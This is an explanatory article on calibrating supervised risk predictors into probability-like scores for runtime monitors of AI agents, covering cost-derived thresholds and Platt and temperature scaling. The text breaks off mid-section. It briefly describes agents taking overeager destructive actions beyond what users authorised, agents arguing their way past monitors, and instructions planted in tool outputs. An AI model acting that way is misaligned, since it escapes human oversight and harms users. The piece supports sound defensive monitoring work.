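# Calibrating a supervised risk predictor into a 0-100 score for monitoring AI agents at runtime

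## What a risk score for an AI agent measures, and what calibration means

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs shell commands, edits files, queries databases and sends messages, often for many steps with nobody watching. A runtime monitor is a separate check that allows or stops each step before it takes effect. Many monitors base that decision on a number called a risk score. When the score is above an alarm threshold, the monitor blocks the step, pauses the agent or sends the step to a human reviewer.

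A risk score often comes from a risk predictor, a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell unsafe agent actions from safe ones. The predictor's direct output is called the raw score. Of a thousand actions with a raw score of 0.87, 870 might be unsafe, or 300, or ten, so neither the raw score nor the "87 out of 100" shown on a dashboard can be assumed to be a probability. Calibration uses labelled examples that the predictor never trained on to correct either the score or the threshold it is compared against, and builders of monitors differ on which to correct.

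### What the monitor receives

The narrowest input is a single action. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of systems with several agents, includes a monitor that passes each message or tool call to a small language model without any history. The model returns a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1, and the monitor blocks at 0.5 unless the operator sets another threshold. The monitor in *HARDE* (2026) receives the user's visible request, the trajectory so far (the earlier steps of the task) and the next proposed tool call, and returns a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 0 as clearly appropriate and 100 as clearly concerning or deceptive, but this definition doesn't tie a score of 70 to any frequency.

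An agent's earlier actions matter because harm can build up over steps that look routine. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that locates an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Any of those calls could be ordinary office work, but in that order they expose confidential data. The paper's monitor compresses the task and the trajectory into a fixed-size state and uses it to score each proposed action, which takes about 25 milliseconds per call.

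More input does not always help, though. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the monitor for the company's coding agent, the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check, and the tool outputs, where an attacker might have planted instructions. Putting both back made the monitor worse on a test set of overeager actions. Taking the user's messages away as well gave the lowest share of missed dangerous actions, but the monitor then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. (This monitor is a prompted language model with a yes-or-no answer, so it is a neighbour of the risk predictor rather than an instance of it.)

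A supervised predictor takes numbers as input. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's whole plan by nine features, including its length, its estimated cost, the variety of its tools and whether any step is irreversible or touches sensitive data. A logistic regression turns these features into a score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a probe, a very small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, in this case from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe needs roughly a millionth of the compute that a separate language-model monitor would.

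Correcting a score afterward cannot restore information missing from the input. Two plans with identical features get the same score, even if the users' intentions differ. Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS on AgentHarm, a benchmark where harmful and harmless requests often call the same tools, and it did no better than its hand-written rules alone.

### What "unsafe" means as a label

A predictor learns to reproduce its labels, so what the score means depends on who did the labeling, which event they labeled, and how far ahead they looked.

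The labels in *NEXUS* come from nine templates that generate plans and their labels together, with no person judging individual cases. Lin and colleagues started from benchmarks that mostly had one label per trajectory. They had a language model propose a label for every step, and two people then reviewed the proposals independently. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o judge both the training and the evaluation data, and dropped every sample that it placed in the middle of its scale or rated with low confidence. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes borderline cases from the test sets that a deployed monitor would still meet. The choice of judge also determines what calibration means. McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes mostly underestimate the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels. A perfectly calibrated probe would give the probability that GPT-4o calls an interaction high-stakes.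 People might judge the same interaction differently, though hand-labelled samples showed substantial agreement with GPT-4o.

The event being scored varies as much as who judges it. "High-stakes" covers a request for medical advice in which nobody does anything wrong. Anthropic counts actions as dangerous when they exceed what the user authorised. It collected 52 of these from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or the action was flagged afterwards. Under that definition, the same deletion is safe if the user asked for it and unsafe if not. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the destructive command but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

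Severity is separate from probability. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded flagged sessions from 0 to 10 by the harm done, with 7 for damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. A small chance of a grade 9 calls for different handling than a near-certain grade 1. A score that combines probability and severity may be useful, but it is not a probability.

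Risk scores also differ in the period they cover. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, as defined by domain experts, from its current state. Lin and colleagues train on two targets. One marks actions that would directly cause the hazard. The other covers later hazards by giving a step d steps before the hazard the value exp(−(d − 1)/ρ), up to a limit of K steps, where the constant ρ sets how fast the value fades. With ρ = 2, a step three steps before the hazard gets exp(−1), or 0.37, even though the hazard did follow in that trajectory. A predictor that fits these targets perfectly will output 0.37 there, which an operator could misread as a 37% chance of a hazard within K steps.

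### Why a raw score is not a probability

Some predictors produce scores that don't resemble probabilities. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) points out that a support vector machine's score is a case's signed distance from the boundary between two classes. We can't tell how often cases at a distance of 2 belong to the positive class without comparing such distances with outcomes. Rescaling the distance to between 0 and 1 doesn't add that information.

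Hand-made scores have the same problem. *FinHarness* (2026), a monitor for financial agents, assigns 0.85, a value its designers chose, to a tool call whose parameters match a list of dangerous ones, and up to 0.70 to a call with odd arguments. It then takes the largest of several such values as the risk.

Neural networks can output values on a probability scale, but flexible models tend to be overconfident, meaning that their outputs are closer to 0 and 1 than their accuracy warrants. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) had six general-purpose language models choose between "flag" and "do not flag" for items from seven safety benchmarks, and took each model's probability for its chosen option as its confidence. All six were overconfident. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports the same tendency for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which were built to moderate content. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues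 mostly had the opposite error, with scores that were too low, so an operator cannot assume that lowering the scores will correct them.

Training data also distorts the score. Unsafe actions are rare, but developers often train on a set that is half safe and half unsafe. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for such rebalancing, concludes that rebalancing makes the predicted probabilities for the rare class too high.

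### Calibration and how to measure it

A score is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

P(unsafe | score = p) = p.

If a monitor is calibrated, one in five of the actions it scores 0.2 will turn out to be unsafe. Calibration describes groups of actions, so a single outcome can't show that a score of 0.2 was wrong. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that judging a forecaster takes a large and varied set of forecasts. Two calibrated monitors can also score the same action differently if they receive different inputs. Suppose 5% of all commands that delete a branch are unsafe. A monitor that receives only the command is calibrated if it gives each of them 0.05. A monitor that also receives the user's request could be calibrated while giving 0.01 to one deletion and 0.60 to the next.

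Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which sorts cases into bins by score and plots each bin's observed share of events against its average score. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Silva Filho and colleagues give an early example, a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, eight (53%) were followed by rain, so the point for this bin lies above the diagonal and its forecasts were somewhat too low. An overconfident risk predictor produces points below the diagonal at high scores, where fewer actions are unsafe than the score implies, and above it at low scores.

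The expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes the diagram as one number. It is the average absolute gap between each bin's average score and its observed share of unsafe cases, with bins weighted by the number of cases in them, so a perfect result is zero. The result depends on how the bins are drawn. *Calibrate* (2022) shows a model that looks well calibrated when bins hold equal numbers of cases and badly calibrated when they have equal width. Published figures also differ in what they compare. Hu's ECE compares a model's confidence in its chosen answer with its accuracy, but the definition that matters for a risk score compares the predicted probability of "unsafe" with the observed share of unsafe cases.

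The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for an unsafe case and 0 for a safe one. Lower is better, and a predictor minimises its expected score by outputting the true probability. Unlike ECE, the Brier score needs no bins and also reflects how well the predictor separates unsafe cases from safe ones.

Discrimination is the ability to rank unsafe cases above safe ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores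 leaves the ROC curve unchanged.

### Calibrated and useless, wrong and perfect

In an invented but plausible example, an agent service handles 1,000,000 tool calls a month, and 1,000 of them are unsafe. The base rate, the share of all actions that are unsafe, is 0.1%. Reviewing a call costs $5 and stops the call if it is unsafe. An unsafe call that nobody reviews costs $500.

Suppose a monitor gives each of a million calls a score of 0.001, and exactly 0.1% of the calls are unsafe. The score is calibrated and its ECE is zero, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish unsafe calls from safe ones. Every comparison between an unsafe and a safe call is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold raises an alarm on either every call or none. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the general point that a model can be calibrated yet far from the true classifier.

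Now suppose another monitor gives 0.6 to each of the 1,000 unsafe calls and 0.4 to everything else. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 catches every unsafe call with no false alarms. But its scores are far off as probabilities, because they add up to 400,200 expected unsafe calls a month instead of 1,000. Its ECE is 0.4. Its Brier score is 0.16, about 160 times worse than the 0.000999 of the constant score, which can't separate unsafe calls from safe ones at all.

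Dimitriadis and colleagues split the mean score into miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score a constant forecast at the base rate would get. For the constant monitor this is 0 − 0 + 0.000999. For the other monitor it is 0.16 − 0.000999 + 0.000999, so its discrimination is the maximum possible and its mean score comes entirely from miscalibration. A calibration map, which is a function from raw scores to probabilities fitted on labelled examples, can correct this. Sending 0.4 to 0 and 0.6 to 1 corrects the second monitor completely. No map can give the constant monitor any discrimination, because it only ever outputs one score.

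Real monitors show milder versions of both cases. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares models that screen text for harmful content. Qwen3Guard is among the strongest classifiers in that comparison, but has some of the less reliable confidence estimates. In Hu's main ranking of five models, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest calibration error but misses 54% of the harmful items, more than any other. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, in which someone plants hostile instructions in text that an agent will read. Two fine-tuned detectors were overconfident despite an AUROC near 0.998. Dividing their raw scores by a fitted constant roughly halved the ECE, from about 0.011 to 0.005. The detectors still wrongly flagged the same harmless inputs, because a case above 0.5 before the division stays above 0.5 after it.

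### From scores to alarms

Once there is a threshold, the operator mostly cares about three rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that trigger an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that do. Precision is the share of alarms that concern an unsafe case. Say the monitor in the running example has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
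|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Safe calls | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All calls | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 800 out of 10,790, or 7.4%, so about 12 of every 13 alarms are for harmless calls. The monitor still saves money. The reviews cost $53,950 and the 200 missed calls cost $100,000, for a total of $153,950, compared with $500,000 without a monitor. This calculation overstates the savings because it assumes that a review always stops an unsafe call. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it.

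The low precision comes from the base rate, and test results can hide it. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues has a mean AUROC above 0.91 but detects only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate (the best language-model monitor in their comparison detects 55%). Half the cases in their evaluation sets are high-stakes, so those rates give the probe a precision of almost 98%. If one case in a thousand were positive, the same rates would produce 430 true alarms and 9,990 false ones per million cases, a precision of 4%. For its coding agent, Anthropic reports 0.4% false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls and 17% misses on 52 real overeager actions. The miss rate is rough because it reflects only about nine missed actions. At the base rate of the running example, these rates would give a precision of only 17%.

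One approach is to make the score a calibrated probability, so that the threshold follows from the $5 and the $500. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) says that calibration yields "an actionable threshold rather than a tuned constant". The other approach leaves the score on the predictor's original scale and sets the threshold from a false-alarm budget, which is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. Lin and colleagues take this approach and set their thresholds using only safe trajectories.

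## The first view: the score should be a probability

An operator who knows that a call has a 3% chance of being unsafe can weigh that chance against the effort of a review and the damage the call might do, which isn't possible with a score of 3 on an undefined scale. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* makes this argument for robots, calling a risk score "only useful for a safety decision if its numerical value means something". The paper's system predicts the outcome of 16 candidate movements over the next two seconds and estimates the probability that each ends in a collision before the robot moves. Training without a calibration term hardly affected the ranking (AUROC went from 0.88 to 0.87), but the ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.14, so a fixed threshold no longer corresponded to the stated risk.

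### ProbGuard's threshold on staying safe

ProbGuard, a monitor by Wang and colleagues, applies the same idea to agents, although it has no classifier. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then counts how often the agent moved from one combination of facts to another in recorded runs. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 observed steps from the same state, which gives that move a probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard combines these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.

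ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. In the household example, the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Its estimated chance of staying safe is 0.86, and θ is 0.9, so the chance of a violation is 0.14, above the permitted 0.1. The monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and the agent can turn off the stove before it leaves.

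Wang and colleagues call this scale "domain-independent and immediately interpretable". They contrast it with REDriver, a driving monitor whose score measures how far a vehicle is from breaking a rule, in units that mix speed and distance. At a threshold of 0.4, REDriver gave no advance warning in two traffic scenarios where ProbGuard warned 13 to 16 seconds ahead. The monitors also predict differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the scale.

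In the driving tests, though, Wang and colleagues chose θ by counting false alarms on safe drives. The false-alarm rate was 0% at 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, so they recommend 0.3 for practical use. Taken literally, that setting lets a car continue until the predicted chance of a violation passes 70%, and few people would choose to accept that much risk. Choosing a threshold by the probability it represents requires judging how bad a missed violation is relative to a false alarm.

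### Deriving the threshold from four costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the four possible combinations of decision and outcome. The running example fills them in as follows:

| | Call is unsafe | Call is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Review the call | c₁₁ = $5 | c₁₀ = $5 |
| Let it through | c₀₁ = $500 | c₀₀ = $0 |

If the call is unsafe with probability p, a review has an expected cost of p·c₁₁ + (1 − p)·c₁₀. Letting the call through has an expected cost of p·c₀₁ + (1 − p)·c₀₀. The review is worthwhile when its expected cost is no higher, which rearranges to

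(1 − p)(c₁₀ − c₀₀) ≤ p(c₀₁ − c₁₁).

The two sides are equal at the threshold

p* = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁).

In the running example, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 500 − 5), or 1%. Whenever a review costs the same for safe and unsafe calls and always stops the unsafe ones, the formula reduces to the review cost divided by the prevented loss. The operator breaks even at 1% because reviewing 100 calls at that level costs $500 and prevents one $500 loss, even though the other 99 calls are safe.

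The formula works only if a mistake costs more than the correct decision in each column. If an unsafe call did less than $5 of damage, no review would be worth its cost. All four costs must also use the same baseline, which Elkan shows is easy to get wrong. A well-known credit dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to refusing a bad one. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash afterwards whoever the applicant was, so the two refusals must have equal entries. The inconsistency doesn't change the threshold in this case, because the formula gives 1/6 whether the 1 is entered as a cost of refusing a good customer or as a profit from lending to one. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses the same costs but puts the threshold for a calibrated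 model at 1/5, which is the ratio of the two costs rather than the result of Elkan's formula.

A monitor's operator could set the threshold too low by entering $0 for the review of an unsafe call, on the grounds that the alarm was correct. The reviewer still costs $5. With $500 at stake, the error barely matters because the threshold falls only from 1% to 0.99%, but with $10 at stake it falls from 50% to 33%.

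Reviews also miss some unsafe calls. If reviews stop a share s of all unsafe calls, they prevent an average loss of s × $500 per unsafe call, and the threshold becomes 5 / (500s). At the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's commissioned study, the average prevented loss would be $68, and the threshold would rise to 7.4%.

The response to an alarm can matter as much as the threshold. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, and changed only what happened after an alarm. Sending alarms to a scripted recovery routine, instead of stopping and resetting the robot, cut the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. But on the two main conditions, no monitor was shown to have a lower cost than never intervening. When the researchers picked thresholds to minimise cost on validation data, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on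 new data, which amounts to turning the monitor off.

### What a distorted score costs

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that calibrating a score and cutting it at p* is the cheapest rule that uses the score alone. They also work out what miscalibration costs. Let c(s) be the share of unsafe calls among those with raw score s. Wherever the raw score and the calibrated one lead to different decisions, the expected extra cost per call is

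(c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁) × |c(s) − p*|,

and elsewhere it is zero. In the running example the first factor is $500.

Suppose that a predictor is overconfident and doubles the true log-odds, where the log-odds of p are ln(p / (1 − p)). This squares the odds. An underconfident predictor might instead halve the log-odds, which takes the square root of the odds:

| True risk | Overconfident raw score | Underconfident raw score |
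|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.000001% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 0.28% | 18.7% |
| 9.1% | 1.0% | 24.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The operator sets the threshold at 1% without correcting the score. With the overconfident predictor, a call reaches that threshold only when its true risk is at least about 9.1%. (A score of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so the true odds are 1 to √99, or about 1 to 9.95.) Calls with a true risk of 5% score 0.28% and pass unreviewed. Among 1,000 such calls, 50 are unsafe on average, for an expected loss of $25,000. Reviewing all of them would cost $5,000, which is $20,000 less. The formula gives the same difference, since 500 × (0.05 − 0.01) is $20 per call.

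An overconfident monitor misses danger because overconfidence pushes scores away from 50%. A sensible threshold for rare, harmful events is far below 50%, so scores near it are pushed down, and some dangerous actions fall below the threshold. If the threshold were exactly 50%, neither overconfidence nor underconfidence would change any decision.

The underconfident predictor has the opposite problem. A raw score of 1% corresponds to a true risk of about 0.01%. Even a call at the service's base rate of 0.1% scores 3.1% and goes to a reviewer. Reviewing 1,000 such calls costs $5,000 and prevents an expected loss of $500, a net loss of $4.50 per call. If 200,000 of the service's million monthly calls carried this risk, reviewing them would prevent about $100,000 of damage but cost $1,000,000, twice the $500,000 the operator would lose with no monitor.

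Missing a harmful call can cost $500, while a needless review costs $5. In these two examples, the waste peaks at about $41 per call for the overconfident predictor and just under $5 for the underconfident one, but low-risk calls are usually far more common. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* notes that the usual correction methods generally ignore any difference in cost between overestimating and underestimating risk.

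Calibration does not remove the loss that comes from giving the same score to calls with different risks, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the grouping loss. Suppose 1,000 calls score 0.5% and five of them are unsafe on average, so the score is calibrated. But 900 of the calls are harmless, and the other 100 each carry a 5% risk. The operator reviews none and loses an expected $2,500, although reviewing the risky 100 would cost only $500.

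*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates tool-using agents, which gives some idea of how these effects add up over a task. Its controller multiplies the probability that a call is wrong by the harm it would do if wrong, and uses the product to decide whether to execute the call, verify it, run it in a sandbox or ask a human. With calibrated probabilities, 7.02% of 20-call tasks contained a seriously harmful error, against 8.22% with raw scores. The gap is small partly because Zhang and colleagues adjusted both versions to use the same amount of computing on checks, which made up for some of the distortion. When they halved the calibrated probabilities instead, the controller checked less and the figure rose to 16.6%. These numbers all depend on assumed costs and assumed success rates for the checks.

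The effect was smaller in the robot paper. Removing the calibration term lowered task success by two percentage points, which is within the noise of the 600 trials. A separate rule-based check blocked dangerous movements regardless of the learned score, which limited the damage an inaccurate probability could do.

### Other uses of a probability

The same probability can be used with different thresholds. If a review costs $5 and always works, a tool whose misuse costs $50 needs review when the probability of misuse is above 10%, while one that could do $50,000 of damage needs it above 0.01%. Each threshold is the cost of review divided by the cost of misuse. Elkan gives an example in which the stakes vary within one type of decision. A bank loses the full amount x if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% of x on a legitimate one. Refusing a payment is worth $20 if it was fraudulent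 and costs $20 in annoyance if it wasn't. The bank should then refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x), which is 15.5% for a payment of $100 and 2.1% for one of $10,000.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent monitor that estimates the probability of a violation within a set number of steps and compares it with a threshold that depends on the task category. Depending on the deployment, the monitor then blocks the action, warns the agent, pauses for approval or suggests a safer alternative.

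Several responses call for several cut-offs, and the same arithmetic supplies them. Take the success rates that Zhang and colleagues assume, where automatic verification removes 58% of errors and human approval removes 96%. Suppose that verification costs $0.50 and approval $5. For a call with probability p of a $500 loss, the expected costs are:

- 500p for letting it through
- 0.50 + 210p for verifying it
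- 5 + 20p for asking a human

Letting the call through is cheapest when the risk is below 0.17%, verifying it is cheapest between 0.17% and 2.4%, and sending it to a human is cheapest above that. A ranking of the calls would not show where either cut-off falls. *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents* (2026) gives this reason for calibrating a recognition system that can request another sensor or hand a case over. Its decision rule uses probabilities "as decision evidence rather than only as a class ranking".

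Probabilities also make it possible to combine predictors. Suppose one monitor examines the command and gives a 0.5% risk, while another examines the earlier steps and gives 0.8%. Both are below the 1% threshold. If the two kinds of evidence are independent once we know whether a call is safe, the combined odds are the product of the two odds divided by the odds at the base rate. With a base rate of 0.1% this gives

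(1/199 × 1/124) / (1/999) ≈ 0.040,

or a risk of 3.9%, well above the threshold. Each monitor had found the call several times riskier than average, and together that justifies a review. Taking the larger of the two scores, as FinHarness does with its hand-made values, would let the call through. The independence assumption matters here, because two monitors that react to the same clue would count it twice.

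Finally, calibrated probabilities add up to the expected number of unsafe calls. Zhang and colleagues point out that this holds even when the calls in a task depend on one another. If a calibrated monitor sends 40,000 calls a month to review, and the probabilities add up to 820 for those calls and 180 for the rest, the operator can expect to pay $200,000 for reviews and to miss about 180 unsafe calls, which would cost $90,000. Before raising the threshold to 2%, the operator can add up the probabilities between 1% and 2% to estimate how many more unsafe calls would get through. With raw scores, the operator could predict the number of reviews, but not how many unsafe calls the reviewers would find or how many would get through.

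### Whether the probability deserves the trust

All of this depends on accurate labels and on a calibration set that matches the deployed agent. If the labellers overlook half of the unsafe calls in every risk group, a predictor perfectly calibrated to those labels will report half the true risk, and a threshold set at 1% will correspond to a true risk of 2%. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* acknowledges both weaknesses. Its collision labels are exact in simulation but would come from force and tracking sensors on real robots, and a new building or new lighting can undo the calibration.

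ProbGuard's driving results are a more concrete warning. Wang and colleagues call its probabilities well calibrated, but they don't compare them with observed frequencies of violations. They learned the driving models from 30 runs per scenario, in scenarios chosen because they led to violations. If the probabilities were also right for everyday driving, at least half of the drives with an alarm at θ = 0.5 would end in a violation. Since 75% of safe drives also raised an alarm, at least 43% of all drives would have to end in a violation. That rate may be realistic for a stress test, but not for everyday traffic.

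Defenders of the first view can reply that an operator who avoids probabilities still relies on one. Suppose an operator leaves the overconfident score uncorrected and picks a threshold of 1% because it sounds cautious. The true risk at that threshold is 9.1%, which is the right place to start reviewing only if an unsafe call costs about $55. The operator has unintentionally acted as if the loss were $55 instead of $500. As long as risk rises with the score, every threshold, including one set by a false-alarm budget, implies a ratio between the cost of a review and the loss it prevents.

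Moving the threshold requires the same estimation as calibrating the scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that when risk rises with the score, an adjusted threshold on the raw score does as well as calibration. In the overconfident example, a raw threshold of 0.01% would produce the same decisions as a calibrated threshold of 1%. But to find the 0.01%, the operator must already know how raw scores relate to true risk, which is the information a calibration map contains. Elkan himself recommends an adjusted threshold for naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type that tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. For one decision where the harm from each kind of error is fixed, the choice between the two methods is a matter of convenience. Calibration becomes more useful when those harms change or when several tools share a predictor.

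The reply is right that every threshold implies a trade-off between false alarms and missed unsafe calls, but that doesn't mean the operator can estimate the trade-off well. In the running example, only one call in a thousand is unsafe, so evidence about risks near 1% accumulates slowly. Measuring a false-alarm rate is easier because it requires only safe calls, which are plentiful.

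## How Platt scaling and isotonic regression turn scores into probabilities

Fitting a calibration map requires both safe and unsafe calls, because the map estimates what share of calls at each raw score are unsafe. A more flexible map can correct more kinds of distortion, but fitting it reliably requires more unsafe examples.

### Splitting the data

A developer needs three sets of labelled calls: one to train the predictor, one to fit the map (the calibration set) and one to test the resulting probabilities. A developer with 400 labelled unsafe calls could use 240 for training, 80 for calibration and 80 for testing, and divide the safe calls among the three sets too.

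Fitting the map on the training set instead tends to preserve the predictor's overconfidence. A flexible predictor can nearly memorise its training examples, so that all 240 unsafe calls score above 0.95 and no safe call does. A map fitted to those scores will turn any score above 0.95 into a probability near 100%, but perhaps only 60% of new calls with such scores are unsafe, because the predictor has not memorised them.

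The test set also has to be separate. Isotonic regression, for example, always has an ECE of zero on the examples used to fit it, because it sets each probability to the share of unsafe calls among the examples assigned that probability. Testing whether those probabilities are accurate for new calls requires examples that weren't used for fitting.

All the actions from one task belong in the same set. If an agent deletes thirty old log files, the thirty calls share a user request, a folder and probably a label. A random split would scatter them over all three sets, and the predictor would do almost as well on the calibration calls as on its training calls. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) avoids this by keeping related questions together when calibrating language models that grade answers. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025)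 calibrates a predictor that estimates from camera images whether a robot will stay safe, and goes further by taking each calibration example from a separate run. Eighty unsafe calls from five tasks also carry far less information than 80 from 80 tasks.

Mao and colleagues resampled their training data until half of it was safe and half unsafe. This kind of resampling duplicates examples, so the developer should split the data first to keep copies of one call from ending up in both the training set and the calibration set. The calibration set should keep the mix of safe and unsafe calls that the monitor will receive, because that mix sets the map's overall level of risk.

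The predictor can't learn from calls held out for calibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) point out in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* that the calibrated models in their comparison have a calibration map but also had less training data than the uncalibrated ones. If a calibrated model's probabilities are worse, either difference could be responsible. Cross-validation wastes less data. The developer trains five predictors, each on four fifths of the tasks, uses each to score the fifth it wasn't trained on, and fits one map to the pooled scores.

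### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose raw scores are distances. It fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B)),

where f is the raw score and A and B are two fitted numbers. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −(A·f + B),

so the map is a straight line on the log-odds scale. A controls how steep the line is, and is normally negative so that a higher score means a higher risk. B moves the whole line up or down.

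The parameter A corrects overconfidence and underconfidence. The overconfident predictor from the previous section doubled the true log-odds. If f is the log-odds of its output, setting A = −0.5 and B = 0 undoes the doubling exactly, so a raw score of 0.01% becomes a probability of 1%. The underconfident predictor, which halved the log-odds, needs A = −2.

B corrects scores that are all too high or all too low. A predictor trained on a set in which half the calls are unsafe gives 50% to a call whose features are equally common among safe and unsafe calls. At a base rate of 0.1%, the true risk of that call is 0.1%, which is −6.9 in log-odds. Setting B = 6.9 corrects this, and fitting B on a calibration set with the right base rate will give that value.

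Platt scaling chooses A and B to minimise the log loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. An unsafe call given a 50% probability of being unsafe adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, one given 1% adds 4.6, and one given 0% makes the loss infinite. If every unsafe example scores above every safe one, the loss keeps falling as the curve gets steeper, and the curve approaches a jump from 0% to 100%.

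Platt prevented this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets:

t₊ = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for unsafe examples, and t₋ = 1 / (N₋ + 2) for safe ones,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of unsafe and safe examples. The fit then minimises

−Σ [t·ln(p) + (1 − t)·ln(1 − p)].

With three unsafe examples, the target for each is 0.8, so fitting does not push the curve toward 100%. With 80 unsafe examples, the target rises to 0.988. Softening the targets hardly affects the overall level of risk, because at the best value of B the fitted probabilities add up to the sum of the targets, which is 80.02 for 80 unsafe and 79,920 safe examples.

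### When a sigmoid has the wrong shape

Platt scaling's straight line between raw score and log-odds is exactly right if the scores of safe and unsafe calls each follow a normal distribution with the same variance. The slope is then the difference between the two averages divided by that variance. If safe calls average 0, unsafe calls average 2 and the variance is 1, each one-point increase in raw score multiplies the odds that a call is unsafe by e², or about 7.4.

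When the safe and unsafe scores have unequal spreads, the log-odds follow a parabola instead of a line. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) includes a method called quadratic scaling that adds an f² term for this reason. Suppose the unsafe scores in the example have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The risk is then lowest at a score of −0.67 and rises as the score falls further. No map that always increases with the score can reproduce this, and the developer might do better to find out why some unsafe calls score so low.

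Platt scaling also fits poorly when the true risk has a ceiling below 100%. Anthropic's monitor often recognised a destructive command but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. If 40% of such commands are unauthorised and the predictor can't tell which, the true risk levels off at 40% no matter how high the score goes. A sigmoid keeps climbing towards 100%, so fitting it to the middle scores makes it overestimate the risk at the top, while fitting it to the top scores makes it too flat in the middle.

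When the raw score is already on a probability scale, some software, including scikit-learn, creates an avoidable version of this problem by putting the score straight into the sigmoid instead of first converting it to log-odds. Raw scores of 0.1% and 1% differ tenfold in odds but by only 0.009 in value, so a sigmoid with A = −8 would give them nearly the same risk, with odds 7% apart. This nearly erases the distinction that matters most to an operator whose threshold is 1%. Skipping the conversion also makes a predictor with perfect probabilities worse, because no choice of A and B preserves them, whereas A = −1 and B = 0 would preserve them on log-odds.

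### Temperature scaling and beta calibration

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single fitted number T, which is the same as Platt scaling with A = −1/T and B = 0. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found this method "surprisingly effective", and in *PIDS-Bench* it roughly halved the calibration error of the prompt-injection detectors.

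Temperature scaling needs little data because it fits only one number, the temperature T, but it can't shift all the scores up or down. A raw score of 50% stays at 50% whatever T is, so temperature scaling is a poor choice for a predictor trained on data that is half unsafe and deployed where one call in a thousand is unsafe.

Beta calibration has three fitted numbers. For a raw score s on a probability scale,

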